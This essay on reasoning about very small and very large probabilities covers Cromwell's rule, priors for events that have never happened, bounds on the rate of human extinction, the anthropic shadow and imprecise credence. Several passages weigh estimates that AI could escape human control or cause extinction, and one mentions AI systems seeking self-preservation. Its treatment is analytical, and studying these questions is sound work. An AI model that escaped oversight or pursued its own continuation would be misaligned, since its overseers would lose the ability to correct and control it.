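Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, rejects the assumption that a credence of zero means "ruled out". A person's state of mind includes the set of possibilities she hasn't excluded as well as her unconditional credences. That set contains the dart hitting the midpoint but not a contradiction. She can therefore answer the argument from bets by refusing to give away the ticket, because she might lose and can't win. She can also revise a credence of zero if she learns that the dart hit one of two exact points, moving to 50 per cent for each, as long as her conditional credences don't depend on the usual formula.

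Easwaran admits that this doesn't refute regularity, but it does show that we can manage without it. His argument is much less help to someone who wants to assign zero to a catastrophe, because it lets a credence rise from zero only if the new evidence also had a credence of zero beforehand, like the news that the dart hit one of two exact points. Readings from telescopes and Geiger counters have limited precision, so they usually have a probability above zero. A person who started at zero and updated on them would stay at zero, like Lindley's moon observer.

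An asteroid can hit any part of the Earth's surface, so a catastrophe isn't like hitting an exact point. Cromwell's rule therefore still holds for the events that matter here, even if regularity fails in general. The closest practical problem is with the opposite claim, that a catastrophe can't happen. Someone who spreads her credence smoothly over all possible rates of catastrophe gives no credence to a rate of exactly zero, just as spreading it over all possible biases of a coin gives none to the coin being exactly fair. If she thinks the catastrophe may be physically impossible, she should set aside some credence for that.

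### How near zero a credence may go

Cromwell's rule only requires a probability above zero, so one in a trillion would satisfy it. How far above zero the probability should be depends on the evidence.

We can justify a very low probability for winning a lottery jackpot. If the organisers draw six numbers from 59, there are 45,057,474 possible results, so a ticket with one of them has about a 1 in 45 million chance. We can know this without watching 45 million draws because the balls are nearly identical, the machine mixes them, and we can count the combinations.

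Evidence can still persuade the ticket holder that she has won, even though she starts with such a low probability. Suppose a newspaper prints the wrong numbers once in 1,000 draws, and all wrong sets are equally likely. If she finds her numbers in the paper, she should be 99.9 per cent sure that she has won. The paper is very unlikely to have made a mistake, and even less likely to have made one that matched her ticket.

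No fixed minimum probability above zero can work for everything that isn't strictly impossible, because somebody can always divide the possibilities finely enough that the minimums add up to more than 100 per cent. Some people would rather never go below 1 per cent, but if 101 outcomes exclude one another and each gets at least 1 per cent, the total is at least 101 per cent. A minimum of one in a million fails in the same way for a lottery with more than a million possible results. Ed, who wouldn't go below 5 per cent for a giant eruption at Yellowstone, would reach at least 105 per cent if he applied that minimum to each of 21 separate periods in which the next one might happen.

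The chance of a flawed argument doesn't justify a floor either, since the catastrophe may still be very unlikely if the argument is wrong.

### Large systems and extreme probabilities

From the New World's *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* criticizes such floors in the debate about AI, where some people doubt every specific story of how AI could cause human extinction but still give extinction a probability of a few per cent. It argues that probabilities in large systems often approach 0 or 1. For example, the chance that 20 coins all land heads is less than one in a million, and for 40 coins it's less than one in a trillion.

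A subtler example uses random networks, in which each pair of points has some fixed chance of a link. In a very large network, a route along the links that visits every point exactly once almost certainly doesn't exist if the chance of a link is below a certain threshold, and almost certainly does if the chance is slightly above it. This is true even though the existence of such a route looks like a question with no simple answer.

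The newsletter is right about floors, but its examples don't support a low probability for an AI catastrophe. The coin example is reassuring only if we know that the coins are fair and independent. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that somebody has swapped them all for two-headed ones. The probability that they all land heads is then just over 1 per cent, whether there are 20 coins, 40 or 4,000. Making a system larger doesn't remove an uncertainty that affects every part of it.

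Suppose you know that a network is either well below the threshold or well above it, and you think there's a 30 per cent chance that it's above. The chance that a route exists is then close to 0 or close to 1, but your credence that one exists should be about 30 per cent. This analogy can't support a very low probability of an AI catastrophe without evidence about which side of the threshold AI is on.

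The AI researcher Neel Nanda similarly objected that our thinking about a large system is itself a small system and can easily go wrong. From the New World answers that historical patterns and mathematical models should stand until someone produces contrary evidence or finds a definite flaw. It also suggests that people who make Nanda's argument have theological motives, but their motives are irrelevant. Even the best available model may not be reliable enough to support a probability of one in a trillion.

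The historical evidence is more relevant. In past scientific and industrial revolutions, rapid progress eventually gave way to diminishing returns, and none of them produced anything like superintelligence. This supports a lower estimate, but there have been only a handful of such revolutions, and forecasters who expected slow progress in AI have already been wrong several times. One reader also asked why *Homo sapiens* wiping out other human species doesn't count as evidence. It should count a little, though the cause of their disappearance is disputed.

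Another reader, who puts the risk at a few per cent, reached that figure without a floor, by adding up small probabilities for separate scenarios, such as an AI learning a goal that is incompatible with human life or someone building a destructive system on purpose. Adding is legitimate if the scenarios don't overlap, but the reader wondered whether each small probability had an argument behind it or only a reluctance to say zero. Someone who lists ten scenarios and gives each 0.5 per cent because it seems a suitably small number will get 5 per cent without having learned anything about AI.

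### Estimates close to one

A probability close to one needs the same sort of support, because it puts the opposite outcome close to zero. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) introduces a survey of 111 AI experts by contrasting Roman Yampolskiy, who works on AI safety at the University of Louisville and puts the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99 per cent, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning who considers it effectively zero. Both figures come from social media posts, not from the survey, and the reference for LeCun's gives his probability as less than 1 per cent, which isn't the same as zero. A probability of 0.9 per cent, for example, would be 45 times the threshold for the billion-dollar precaution that halves the risk.

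In October 2026, IBTimes UK's *Artificial Intelligence Carries 99.9% Extinction Chance, University Safety Expert Warns* reported that Yampolskiy put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a century at 99.9 per cent. Moving from 99 to 99.9 per cent reduces the chance of escape from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. That takes as much evidence as going from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, a likelihood ratio of about 10. The newer claim should also normally get a lower probability than the earlier one because it is narrower. It sets a deadline, which the earlier claim didn't, and it requires extinction, whereas an existential catastrophe needn't kill everyone.

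To be 99.9 per cent sure of extinction, a person must give all the ways humanity might survive a combined probability of 1 in 1,000. Nobody might build a sufficiently capable system this century, governments might stop it, developers might learn to control it, or it might escape control but leave some people alive. In an argument with six steps, like Carlsmith's, the steps would need an average probability of about 99.98 per cent to reach 99.9 per cent overall. Carlsmith's own figures ranged from 40 to 95 per cent. A pessimist can reply that there are other routes to extinction, but those need estimates too.

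Yampolskiy argues that nobody can keep a superintelligent AI under control indefinitely. A proof of that would be important, but it wouldn't show that anyone will build one this century, or that losing control means extinction. The proof might also contain a mistake. Suppose extinction is certain if the proof is sound, but there's a 5 per cent chance that it isn't, in which case the chance of extinction is 50 per cent. The overall probability of extinction is then 97.5 per cent, well short of 99.9 per cent.

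Someone who puts the risk from AI at one in a million has just as much to explain. Astronomers can support such a figure for large asteroids because they have counted them and tracked their orbits. A sceptic about AI would need strong evidence that nobody can build a dangerous system, or that people would reliably stop one. Pointing out that AI has never wiped anyone out, or that the scenarios sound like science fiction, isn't enough.

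Field found that the experts least worried about AI tended to know least about AI safety researchers' ideas. For example, those more familiar with "instrumental convergence" (the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as self-preservation) were somewhat less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks. The correlation was weak, at −0.23, and only about a tenth of the people invited to the survey replied. People who already worry about AI may also be more likely to read about it. The result gives sceptics a reason to read the arguments, but it hardly justifies moving anyone to 99 per cent.

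On the log-odds scale, one in a million and 99 per cent are about 80 decibels apart. Moving from the lower estimate to the higher would take eight independent observations, each ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Even 1 per cent and 99 per cent are four such observations apart. People at the two extremes have seen much the same public evidence about AI, so most of the gap must come from their priors or from how they interpret that evidence, and these are the parts of their estimates they most need to defend.

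## Estimating the rate of an event that has never happened

Priors matter most when the record contains no events. Suppose a certain kind of disaster never appears in 100 years of good records. Its observed frequency is zero, but assigning it a probability of zero would break Cromwell's rule. The record doesn't justify a probability of zero either, because a disaster that strikes once every 500 years on average would be absent from about 80% of centuries.

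### What 100 quiet years can tell us

In the eighteenth century, Pierre-Simon Laplace found a way to estimate the probability of an event from a record in which it has never happened. He assumed that before we look at the record, every annual probability between 0 and 1 is equally credible.

To see what follows, imagine a line running from 0 to 1. Drop a marker on it at random to stand for the unknown probability, then drop one point at random for each year. The disaster happens in any year whose point lands to the left of the marker. After 100 quiet years, all 100 points are to the right, so the marker is the leftmost of 101 objects. The disaster happens next year only if the next point lands further left still, which would make it the leftmost of 102. The order of the first 101 objects doesn't affect where the next one ranks, so its chance of being leftmost is 1 in 102. After n quiet years,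 the probability of the disaster next year is therefore

1 / (n + 2),

which is 0.98 per cent when n is 100.

The twentieth-century geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys preferred a prior that gives more weight to probabilities near 0 and 1. (The weight is proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)), which Jeffreys chose so that the answer wouldn't depend on whether people work with probabilities or with odds.) The estimate then becomes

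0.5 / (n + 1),

or 0.50 per cent after 100 quiet years.

The rule of three answers a different question, which is how high the annual probability could be before 100 quiet years would be surprising. If the annual probability is p, the chance of n quiet years is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n.

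For 100 years the limit is about 3 per cent.

Laplace's 0.98 per cent and Jeffreys's 0.50 per cent are credences that the disaster will happen next year, so either can be used directly in the threshold formula. The 3 per cent is an upper limit, and using it as a best estimate would usually be a mistake. If the true rate were any higher than 3 per cent, a record this long with no disasters would occur less than 5 per cent of the time. That alone doesn't mean we should be 95 per cent sure that the true rate is below 3 per cent, because how sure we should be depends on the prior. With Laplace's prior we should be about 95 per cent sure, and with Jeffreys's about 99 per cent.

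The same formulas also work for probabilities near one. If a tester opens 300 parachutes and they all work, the observed success rate is 100 per cent. Laplace's rule gives the next one a 99.67 per cent chance of opening, and Jeffreys's version gives it 99.83 per cent. By the rule of three, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 100 such parachutes would fail. A skydiver would want a much longer test, which could establish a lower failure rate.

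Medical researchers often use the rule of three. If 1,500 people take a new painkiller and none has a particular side effect, the upper limit on that side effect's rate is 1 in 500. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that regulators tell drug companies to use the rule even for side effects found only after a drug goes on sale, and warns that this can make a side effect look more common than it is. A reaction that affects 1 patient in 100,000 could be listed as occurring in 1 in 500 because the trial was small.

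A record with no events also means little if nobody was in a position to notice one. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends that anyone who reads that a drug caused no serious side effects ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. Similarly, medieval chronicles that don't mention damage from solar storms are no evidence that such storms were rare, because there was no electrical equipment to damage.

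### How much the prior matters

Laplace's prior has the same effect as adding two imaginary years to the record, one with a disaster and one without. Jeffreys's adds half a disaster in one imaginary year. If the real record contained 50 disasters in 100 years, both priors would give an estimate of 50 per cent. But when the record contains no disasters, the numerator of each estimate comes entirely from the prior. More quiet years lower both estimates, but even after 10,000 of them Laplace's is still about twice Jeffreys's.

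Over a longer period, the difference is easier to see. Under Laplace's prior, the chance of n quiet years in a row is the chance that the marker is the leftmost of n + 1 objects, or 1/(n + 1). The probability that the next 100 years are quiet, given that the last 100 were, is therefore (1/201) / (1/101), or about 50 per cent. The probability of at least one disaster is also about 50 per cent. With Jeffreys's prior it is about 29 per cent. (Compounding Laplace's 0.98 per cent for 100 years would give 63 per cent, which is too high, because each further quiet year should lower the estimate.)

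Suppose someone instead gives half her credence to the disaster being impossible and spreads the other half evenly over the possible annual probabilities, as Laplace did. A run of 100 quiet years is certain if the disaster is impossible, but has a probability of only 1 in 101 under Laplace's prior. After such a run, she should therefore be about 99 per cent sure that the disaster is impossible.

| Prior | Disaster next year | At least one in the next 100 years |
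| --- | --- | --- |
| Laplace | 0.98% | 50% |
| Jeffreys | 0.50% | 29% |
| Half on "impossible", half Laplace | 0.01% | 0.5% |

All three people have seen the same record, yet their estimates for the next century range from 1 in 2 to 1 in 200. If a precaution is worth taking at a probability of 5 per cent, they can't decide from the record alone whether to take it.

Even the choice of time unit affects the answer. If we treat the record as one quiet century instead of 100 quiet years, Laplace's rule gives the next century a 1 in 3 chance of disaster. The results differ because assuming that every probability per century is equally credible is not the same as assuming this for every probability per year. The annual version is quite pessimistic. Before any quiet years are counted, it implies a 99 per cent chance that the annual probability is above 1 per cent, which is implausible for supervolcanic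 eruptions.

### When to stop using a default prior

Laplace's best-known example was the sunrise. He assumed the sun had risen every day for 5,000 years and calculated odds of about 1.8 million to 1 that it would rise tomorrow. People have ridiculed him for this ever since, usually without mentioning his next sentence, where he said the odds are far greater for anyone who understands what governs the days and seasons. His rule was for someone who knew only that the sun could either rise or not.

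We nearly always know more about an event than that it has not happened yet. Suppose a dam has stood for 100 years, and dams of the same type fail about once in 10,000 dam-years. If we give that experience as much weight as one failure in 10,000 years of observation, the dam's own record lowers the estimate only from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,100. Laplace's rule would give 1 in 102, overestimating the danger about a hundredfold because it ignores every other dam.

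Knowing how a process works can reverse what a quiet record implies. In all the formulas so far, each year without an event lowers the estimated probability of an event in the next. But some geological faults build up strain between earthquakes, so a long quiet period may be a reason to expect an earthquake sooner.

The formulas also assume that the trials are independent once we know the rate. Suppose the 300 parachutes came from three batches of 100, and that a sewing fault would ruin a whole batch. Then the tester has in effect run only three trials, and Laplace's rule gives the next batch a 1 in 5 chance of being faulty. But for another parachute from one of the tested batches, a 99.67 per cent chance of working is too pessimistic.

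Finally, Laplace's rule assumes that the rate stays the same. No two nuclear-armed states have fought a nuclear war in the 77 years since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, which by the rule gives a probability of about 1.3 per cent for next year. But during that time the number of nuclear-armed states grew from two to nine, and the world's stock of warheads rose to more than 70,000 before falling to roughly 12,000. A single rate for the whole period might not be right for any particular year. The 1.3 per cent is a reasonable place to start, but anyone who knows something about today's arsenals and alliances should adjust it.

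### How long humanity has survived

Humanity itself has a much longer record without extinction. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used it to limit the probability that natural causes will wipe us out. They assumed a constant annual rate μ, so that the probability of surviving t years is

e^(−μt).

Fossils from Ethiopia show that anatomically modern humans have existed for about 200,000 years. If the annual rate of extinction were 1 in 87,000, the chance of surviving that long would be e^(−2.3), or about 10 per cent. At 1 in 14,000, it would be less than one in a million. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the true rate is probably below 1 in 87,000 and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. The reasoning is that of the rule of three, with 2.3 or 13.8 in place of the 3.

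The limits become stricter if we start the clock earlier.

| Record of survival | Rate that gives survival a 10% chance | Rate that gives it a one-in-a-million chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200,000 years (fossils from Ethiopia) | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 315,000 years (a fossil from Morocco) | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 2 million years (the genus *Homo*) | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

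The last row is relevant to us only if we count our direct ancestors as part of the same record. A genus survives as long as any of its species does, and several species of *Homo* have died out.

The 10 per cent is the probability of the record given the rate. Someone who started with equal credence in every rate would also end up with a 10 per cent credence that the true rate is above 1 in 87,000. But if she had strong reasons to expect a higher rate, she might still believe in one after seeing the record.

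Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked their limits against other evidence. The highest estimate they found for typical mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 per year for each species. The median species in the human family lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. Because these figures come from actual extinctions, they help to show where the rate might lie as well as its upper limit. Humans may be safer than most of these species because we live almost everywhere and eat almost anything.

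Separate estimates for each natural hazard are also low. Vast lava floods, which probably contributed to several mass extinctions, occur about once every 20 to 30 million years, and exploding stars threaten the Earth even less often. Nobody has described a credible way for a natural pandemic to kill everyone by itself.

Supervolcanoes are the hardest case. One recent study estimates that eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres happen once every 17,000 years, about five times the rate of 1 in 87,000 per year. (Snyder-Beattie and colleagues write that this also exceeds their limit of 1 in 14,000, but it is slightly lower.) At that frequency, humans have lived through about a dozen such eruptions, so the typical one can't be very likely to wipe us out. The largest eruption of the past 2 million years was at Toba in Indonesia, 74,000 years ago, and people in South Africa seem to have thrived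 before and after it.

A rate of 1 in 87,000 per year is about 1 in 870 per century, far above the 1 in 40 million threshold for the billion-dollar precaution against extinction. So the limit doesn't show that precautions against natural extinction are a waste of money. To decide whether they are, a government needs evidence about particular hazards, such as the asteroid counts, which can show that a hazard's probability is well below the limit.

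### Why the limit covers only natural hazards

The calculation is valid only if the danger stayed constant or fell over the whole period. That's plausible for exploding stars, but nuclear weapons have existed for only about 80 of the 200,000 years. By the rule of three, surviving those 80 years excludes only annual extinction rates from nuclear war above about 1 in 27, which could be ruled out without the calculation.

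To illustrate how man-made and natural extinction risks could compare, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use John F. Kennedy's remark that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis were between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause human extinction, the risk in 1962 was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the 1 in 14,000 limit on natural risk. The one-in-a-thousand figure is only an assumption, and many researchers doubt that a nuclear war would kill everyone. Still, even a small probability of extinction per war would be enough for man-made risks to exceed natural ones.

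Some hazards are partly natural and partly man-made. A government might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliate, or air travel might spread a disease that would once have died out in a single valley. The risk analyst Seth Baum has warned that the long record doesn't cover the ways natural hazards could interact with the weak points of modern civilisation. Even so, we can compare these risks with that record. Someone who claims that a naturally occurring disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of wiping us out would need to explain how modern conditions have made such diseases at least 14 times as dangerous as all natural hazards combined could plausibly have been for our ancestors.

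Estimates of purely man-made risks depend mostly on judgement. Toby Ord, who worked on the survival limit, puts the probability of an existential catastrophe in the next century at about 1 in 6, nearly all of it from human activity. He says the figure is meant to be right only to within an order of magnitude. Humanity's long survival doesn't support that figure and is only weak evidence against it.

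### Whether survivors underestimate the danger

Tegmark and Bostrom worried that the cosmic-ray argument relies on a record that only survivors can examine, and the same worry could apply to humanity's own history. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that this survivorship bias makes us underestimate the frequency of disasters that could have killed us. The "shadow" is the set of past disasters that we couldn't have observed.

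The simplest example from Ćirković and colleagues is a volcanic eruption that has a 50 per cent chance of happening in any million years and leaves survivors only one time in ten. Over a million years, the eruption would hit 500 out of 1,000 inhabited planets and kill everyone on 450. Of the 550 planets still inhabited, only 50 would have an eruption in their past. Survivors would therefore find an eruption in 1 history out of 11, although the true chance was 1 in 2, and would underestimate the danger by a factor of 5.5. The factor is larger for deadlier eruptions, so Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence at all in historical estimates for events that would certainly have killed everyone. If that's right, it's a serious problem for estimates based on the 200,000-year record.

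Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this could change their limit. They supposed that humans could study their own past only after some further step, such as the development of language or science, and tried four models of how long that step takes. In the simplest, the step has the same chance of happening each year. Even if it takes billions of years on average, the 10 per cent limit rises only from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000. The rise is small because, if extinction were very frequent, the few species to reach science would mostly have done so early, by luck, and would look back on a short history, unlike ours.

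The limit fails only if the step can almost never happen early. If science always takes exactly 200,000 years, every species that studies its past will find that it has survived at least that long, however dangerous its planet is. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think this is implausible. If humans died out once every 10,000 years on average, their chance of lasting 200,000 years would be about 1 in 500 million, and we would need great confidence to say that science was even less likely to arrive early. They also point out that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe, so the pace of development clearly varied.

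In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas argues that there is no bias to correct. On his view, what we should believe depends on the evidence we have, not on whether we could have had different evidence.

He compares two ways to study a diet. If a researcher looks for ten centenarians who follow it, none of them will have had a fatal heart attack, so their survival is no evidence about the diet. If the researcher instead picks at random ten young people who follow it, and they all live to 100, that is excellent evidence for the diet. Both studies end up with ten centenarians, but only the first study's selection method guaranteed that they had survived. Defenders of the anthropic shadow assume that our situation is like the first study.

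To show that it isn't, Thomas imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars and faces no eruptions. Both study the Earth's geological record. Only Jill could have discovered that an eruption had wiped out life on Earth. But they have found the same record and know the same facts about volcanoes, so it's hard to see why they should disagree about how often eruptions happen. Jill can obviously count the Earth's long survival as evidence that deadly eruptions are rare, so Jack can too.

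Suppose the record covers 11 million years and contains one eruption. The chance of an eruption in each million years might be 1 in 11, the observed frequency, or 1 in 2, which is higher by the factor of 5.5. On either hypothesis, nine eruptions in ten are fatal. The chance of surviving all 11 periods is about 0.14 per cent at the higher rate and 39 per cent at the lower one, so survival favours the lower rate by about 280 to 1. Given survival, a record with exactly one eruption is about four times as likely at the higher rate, which is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues noticed. Combined, the two pieces of evidence still favour the lower rate by about 72 to 1. The odds would be exactly the same for a coin that landed heads once in 11 tosses, with nobody's survival at stake.

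Thomas finds the same gap in Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' test. They took it as given that humans survived long enough to become scientists, then asked what the rest of the record adds. But surviving that long is evidence of a low extinction rate. When Thomas includes it, the original limits need no correction, even if science always takes exactly 200,000 years to develop.

His argument depends on a principle that some philosophers dispute, which is that people should match their credences to known chances even when the outcome affects how many people will exist. Eli Rose (2024) posted the paper under the same title on a forum for effective altruists, where Lukas Finnveden worked out the result of a rival principle, on which you should reason as if you were picked at random from everyone who ever lives. Suppose the risk of extinction per period is either 1 in 2 or 1 in 10, and you start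 with equal credence in each. Surviving one period should ordinarily lower your credence in the higher risk to 36 per cent. On the rival principle, with two planets at risk, it should fall only to about 38 per cent. Another commenter, Trammell, replied that this small difference comes from a separate effect, the "doomsday argument", which raises your credence in hypotheses on which fewer people ever live. The full anthropic shadow, in which survival wouldn't lower your credence in the higher risk at all, would require a principle that, as far as Trammell knew, nobody holds.

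Thomas seems to be right, at least about the original argument. A frequency of zero still underestimates the chance of a deadly disaster, but only for the same reason that it would underestimate the chance of rain after a long dry spell. His argument also undermines Tegmark and Bostrom's objection to the cosmic-ray argument, though physicists still need their other arguments to cover the slow-moving products of a collider.

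### From smaller disasters to larger ones

Another way to estimate the rate of an unprecedented disaster is to count smaller ones and extend the pattern, as astronomers do with asteroids. In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2021), Marani, Katul and colleagues tried this with 395 epidemics that began and ended between 1600 and 1945. They measured each epidemic's intensity as deaths per year divided by the world's population. The influenza pandemic of 1918 to 1920 had an intensity of 5.7 deaths per thousand people per year.

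The intensities followed a single curve over almost four orders of magnitude. At the upper end it is a power law with an extremely fat tail, on which a tenfold increase in intensity makes an epidemic only about five times rarer. On the fitted curve, about 1 epidemic in 290 is at least as intense as the 1918 pandemic. Marani and colleagues then multiplied this fraction by the number of epidemics that begin each year, which has varied widely. At the rate of 2000 to 2019, an epidemic that intense should occur about once in 400 years, which gives a probability of about 22 per cent per century. At the rate around 1918, the expected interval was 91 years.

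These estimates are for an event that has happened. We can extend the curve to epidemics 175 times as intense as 1918, which would kill everyone in the world if they kept up that intensity for a year. At the recent rate of new epidemics, the curve implies one of these about every 16,000 years. If they had occurred that often, humans would have had about a 4 in a million chance of lasting 200,000 years. The comparison is rough, because early humans lived in small, scattered groups and probably had fewer epidemics, but it's still a good reason to think that the curve bends downwards somewhere beyond the data.

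We can't determine from the record of past epidemics alone how likely much deadlier ones are. In *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, Corral (2020) re-examined 72 epidemics since 429 BC, which two other researchers had used to argue that deaths follow a power law. He found that a log-normal curve, whose tail falls away faster, fits at least as well, and he couldn't tell artificial epidemics generated from that curve apart from the real ones. The two curves nearly coincide over most of the record but separate beyond it. About 1.7 per cent of epidemics of the size he studied would kill more than a billion people under his fitted power law, compared with only about 0.25 per cent under his log-normal curve.

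Missing records cause a different problem. Corral's list contains only one epidemic between 735 and 1485, the Black Death, and about one every two years since 2000. Small outbreaks were less likely to be recorded than catastrophes, so severe epidemics make up too large a share of the old records. If we multiply that share by a modern count that includes many more small outbreaks, we will overestimate the danger. Marani and colleagues found that errors of up to 50 per cent in the recorded intensities would make little difference, but their check doesn't cover outbreaks missing from the records.

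Conditions have also changed in ways that could lower or raise the risk. Marani and colleagues left out epidemics after 1945 because vaccines and drugs had begun to end them, so their curve describes a world without much modern medicine and could overstate the present risk. But new diseases have been emerging from animals more often, and they calculate that if the present rate tripled, the interval between epidemics like that of 1918 would fall from 400 years to 127.

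An extrapolation is most convincing when we know why small and large events should follow the same pattern. Even for asteroids, where we know the reason, the estimate for kilometre-sized objects was wrong by a factor of eight. Marani and colleagues don't know why plague, cholera and influenza should all fall on one curve. A virus engineered to be both deadly and contagious might not fall on it, because the curve is based on epidemics from 1600 to 1945, when nobody could make such a virus.

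## Deciding when the evidence supports no single number

No record or curve covers an engineered virus, so well-informed people can study the same facts and still give probabilities that differ a thousandfold. Some would average these figures into a single probability. Others think a range is the most anyone can honestly give, and that governments should base their decisions on the whole range.

### Knight's distinction and Ellsberg's urns

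In 1921 the economist Frank Knight drew the traditional distinction between risk and uncertainty. Under uncertainty, people can list the possible outcomes but can't say how probable each is. Intelligence work almost always involves uncertainty, as Friedman and Zeckhauser (2013) explain in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*. In spring 2011 President Barack Obama asked his advisers how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Their answers ranged from 30 or 40 per cent to 95 per cent. Obama complained that the range gave him "not more certainty but more confusion", and settled on fifty-fifty.

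Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that any such range implies a single number. An analyst who finds estimates of 40 and 80 per cent equally credible should average them, as the technician did with the two kinds of radium, and get 60 per cent. If she finds the higher estimate twice as credible, the weighted average is 67 per cent. Acting on any other figure would contradict her view of how credible the two estimates are. A plain average of four of the figures that Obama heard (40, 60, 80 and 95) is 69 per cent, well above his fifty-fifty.

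Most people don't reason like this, as Daniel Ellsberg pointed out in 1961. If one urn holds 50 red and 50 black marbles and another holds an unknown mix of the two colours, most people prefer to bet on the known urn, whether the prize is for drawing red or black. No single probability can explain both choices. Preferring the known urn for red implies a credence below one half in drawing red from the unknown urn, and preferring it for black implies the same about black, but the two credences have to add up to 1.

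Friedman and Zeckhauser regard the preference for betting on the urn with the known mix as a mistake. Defenders of imprecise credence reply that a person who knows nothing about the other urn's mix has no single credence in red. She has a set of probabilities, perhaps everything from 0 to 1, and is being cautious about the whole set. The defenders' main objection to a single number is that it hides ignorance, since the probability of red would be 50 per cent for both urns. One defender adds that the range should widen gradually as events become less like anything that has happened before.

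The main objection to ranges is that they can leave a choice undecided or lead to a bad one. In a 2010 example from the philosopher Adam Elga, someone's credence in rain is a range from 10 to 80 per cent. One bet costs her $10 if it rains and pays her $15 if it doesn't. A second bet pays her $15 if it rains and costs her $10 if it doesn't. Each is a bad bet at some probabilities in her range, so she may turn down one and then the other, even though together they would earn her $5 whatever the weather.

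Averaging is also difficult because it requires weights. Friedman and Zeckhauser advise someone who knows only the range to use its midpoint, which is harmless for a range of 40 to 80 per cent. For a range of 0.01 to 10 per cent, the midpoint is about 5 per cent, which is the average if every probability in the range is equally credible. If every order of magnitude is equally credible instead, the average is about 1.4 per cent, and the range alone gives no reason to prefer either assumption.

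A plain average is also wrong when the analysts have different evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser imagine two analysts who both start with a 5 per cent probability that a country will attack its neighbour this year. One learns that the country has been secretly importing arms and moves to 30 per cent, while the other learns that its air force has held unannounced exercises and moves to 40 per cent. Someone who knows both facts should assign a higher probability than either analyst. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, Bayes' theorem gives about 84 per cent, whereas the average of the two estimates is 35 per cent.

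### The case against any single probability

A 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, argues that for some catastrophes no amount of care will produce a single number that everyone should accept. It calls a probability "canonical" if all reasonable scientific frameworks reach roughly the same figure from the available evidence. The probability of a huge asteroid impact is canonical because observations of orbits lead these frameworks to similar figures, but the essay argues that this isn't true of the probability that AI will kill everyone.

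The essay describes two ideal reasoners who write every theory as a computer program, each in a different language, and give shorter programs higher priors. Theories in which AI escapes human control are short in one language, and theories in which institutions adapt in time are short in the other. Suppose each group is ten bits shorter in the language that suits it. Each bit saved doubles the prior odds, so one reasoner starts at about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the escape theories and the other at about 1,000 to 1 against. If the escape theories imply a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe and the adaptation theories 0.01 per cent, the reasoners' overall probabilities are about 10 per cent and 0.02 per cent.

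Evidence normally closes such a gap, but according to the essay, both groups of theories predict the same uneventful record up to now, so another quiet year has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and barely changes the priors. New events may even widen the disagreement. Suppose an AI model finds many unknown security flaws in software. One reasoner raises her estimate of the risk because she concludes that AI's abilities are outpacing human control, while the other lowers hers because she expects the scare to lead to regulation.

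The claim about the quiet record holds for only some theories. Suppose the risk is 1 per cent a year under one theory and 0.01 per cent under another. Ten quiet years favour the safer theory by only about 1.1 to 1, but 1,000 quiet years favour it by about 21,000 to 1. The essay's claim that a thousand years of safe AI would never outweigh the priors is therefore too strong. It would be true only if practically all of the risk under the dangerous theory came after the thousand years. The claim is more plausible over the next few years, since the two sides in the 2022 forecasting tournament expected much the same events in the short run.

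In the comments on the essay, one reader imagined a planet that no meteor has ever hit, where astronomers see a moon-sized one approaching. They could predict their extinction from physics without any precedent. The essay's author agreed, because everyone accepts the mechanism in that case, but replied that the mechanism is in dispute with AI. The reader also argued that both sides in the AI debate rely on claims about algorithms, economics and politics, which everyday evidence can test. The author answered that evidence can't discriminate between two theories that predict it identically, because the likelihood ratio is then 1.

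That last statement is true by definition, but it assumes what is in dispute. People who disagree about whether AI will be dangerous usually disagree about earlier events too, such as whether training that makes today's systems safe will also work on more capable ones. The essay's main example doesn't support the statement either. It contrasts Nick Bostrom, who compares building superintelligent AI to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who mocked this reasoning in a parable about an approaching asteroid. But the essay acknowledges in a footnote that Bostrom considers risks from 1 to 99 per cent and asks what to do at each. In this example, the two men disagree mainly about how to decide, not about which probability the record supports.

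New events can widen people's disagreement only if their theories are vague. Under Bayes' theorem, everybody multiplies their odds between two fully specified theories by the same likelihood ratio. The two reasoners respond differently to the security flaws because "AI is dangerous" covers many detailed theories, and they disagree about which of these are likely, for instance about whether governments respond to scares. They can settle that question by watching what governments do. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that two people who agree about which events have probability zero should each be certain that their forecasts will eventually converge, if they keep seeing the same evidence. The theorem doesn't limit how long this takes, so the essay's claim could still hold within the time policymakers have.

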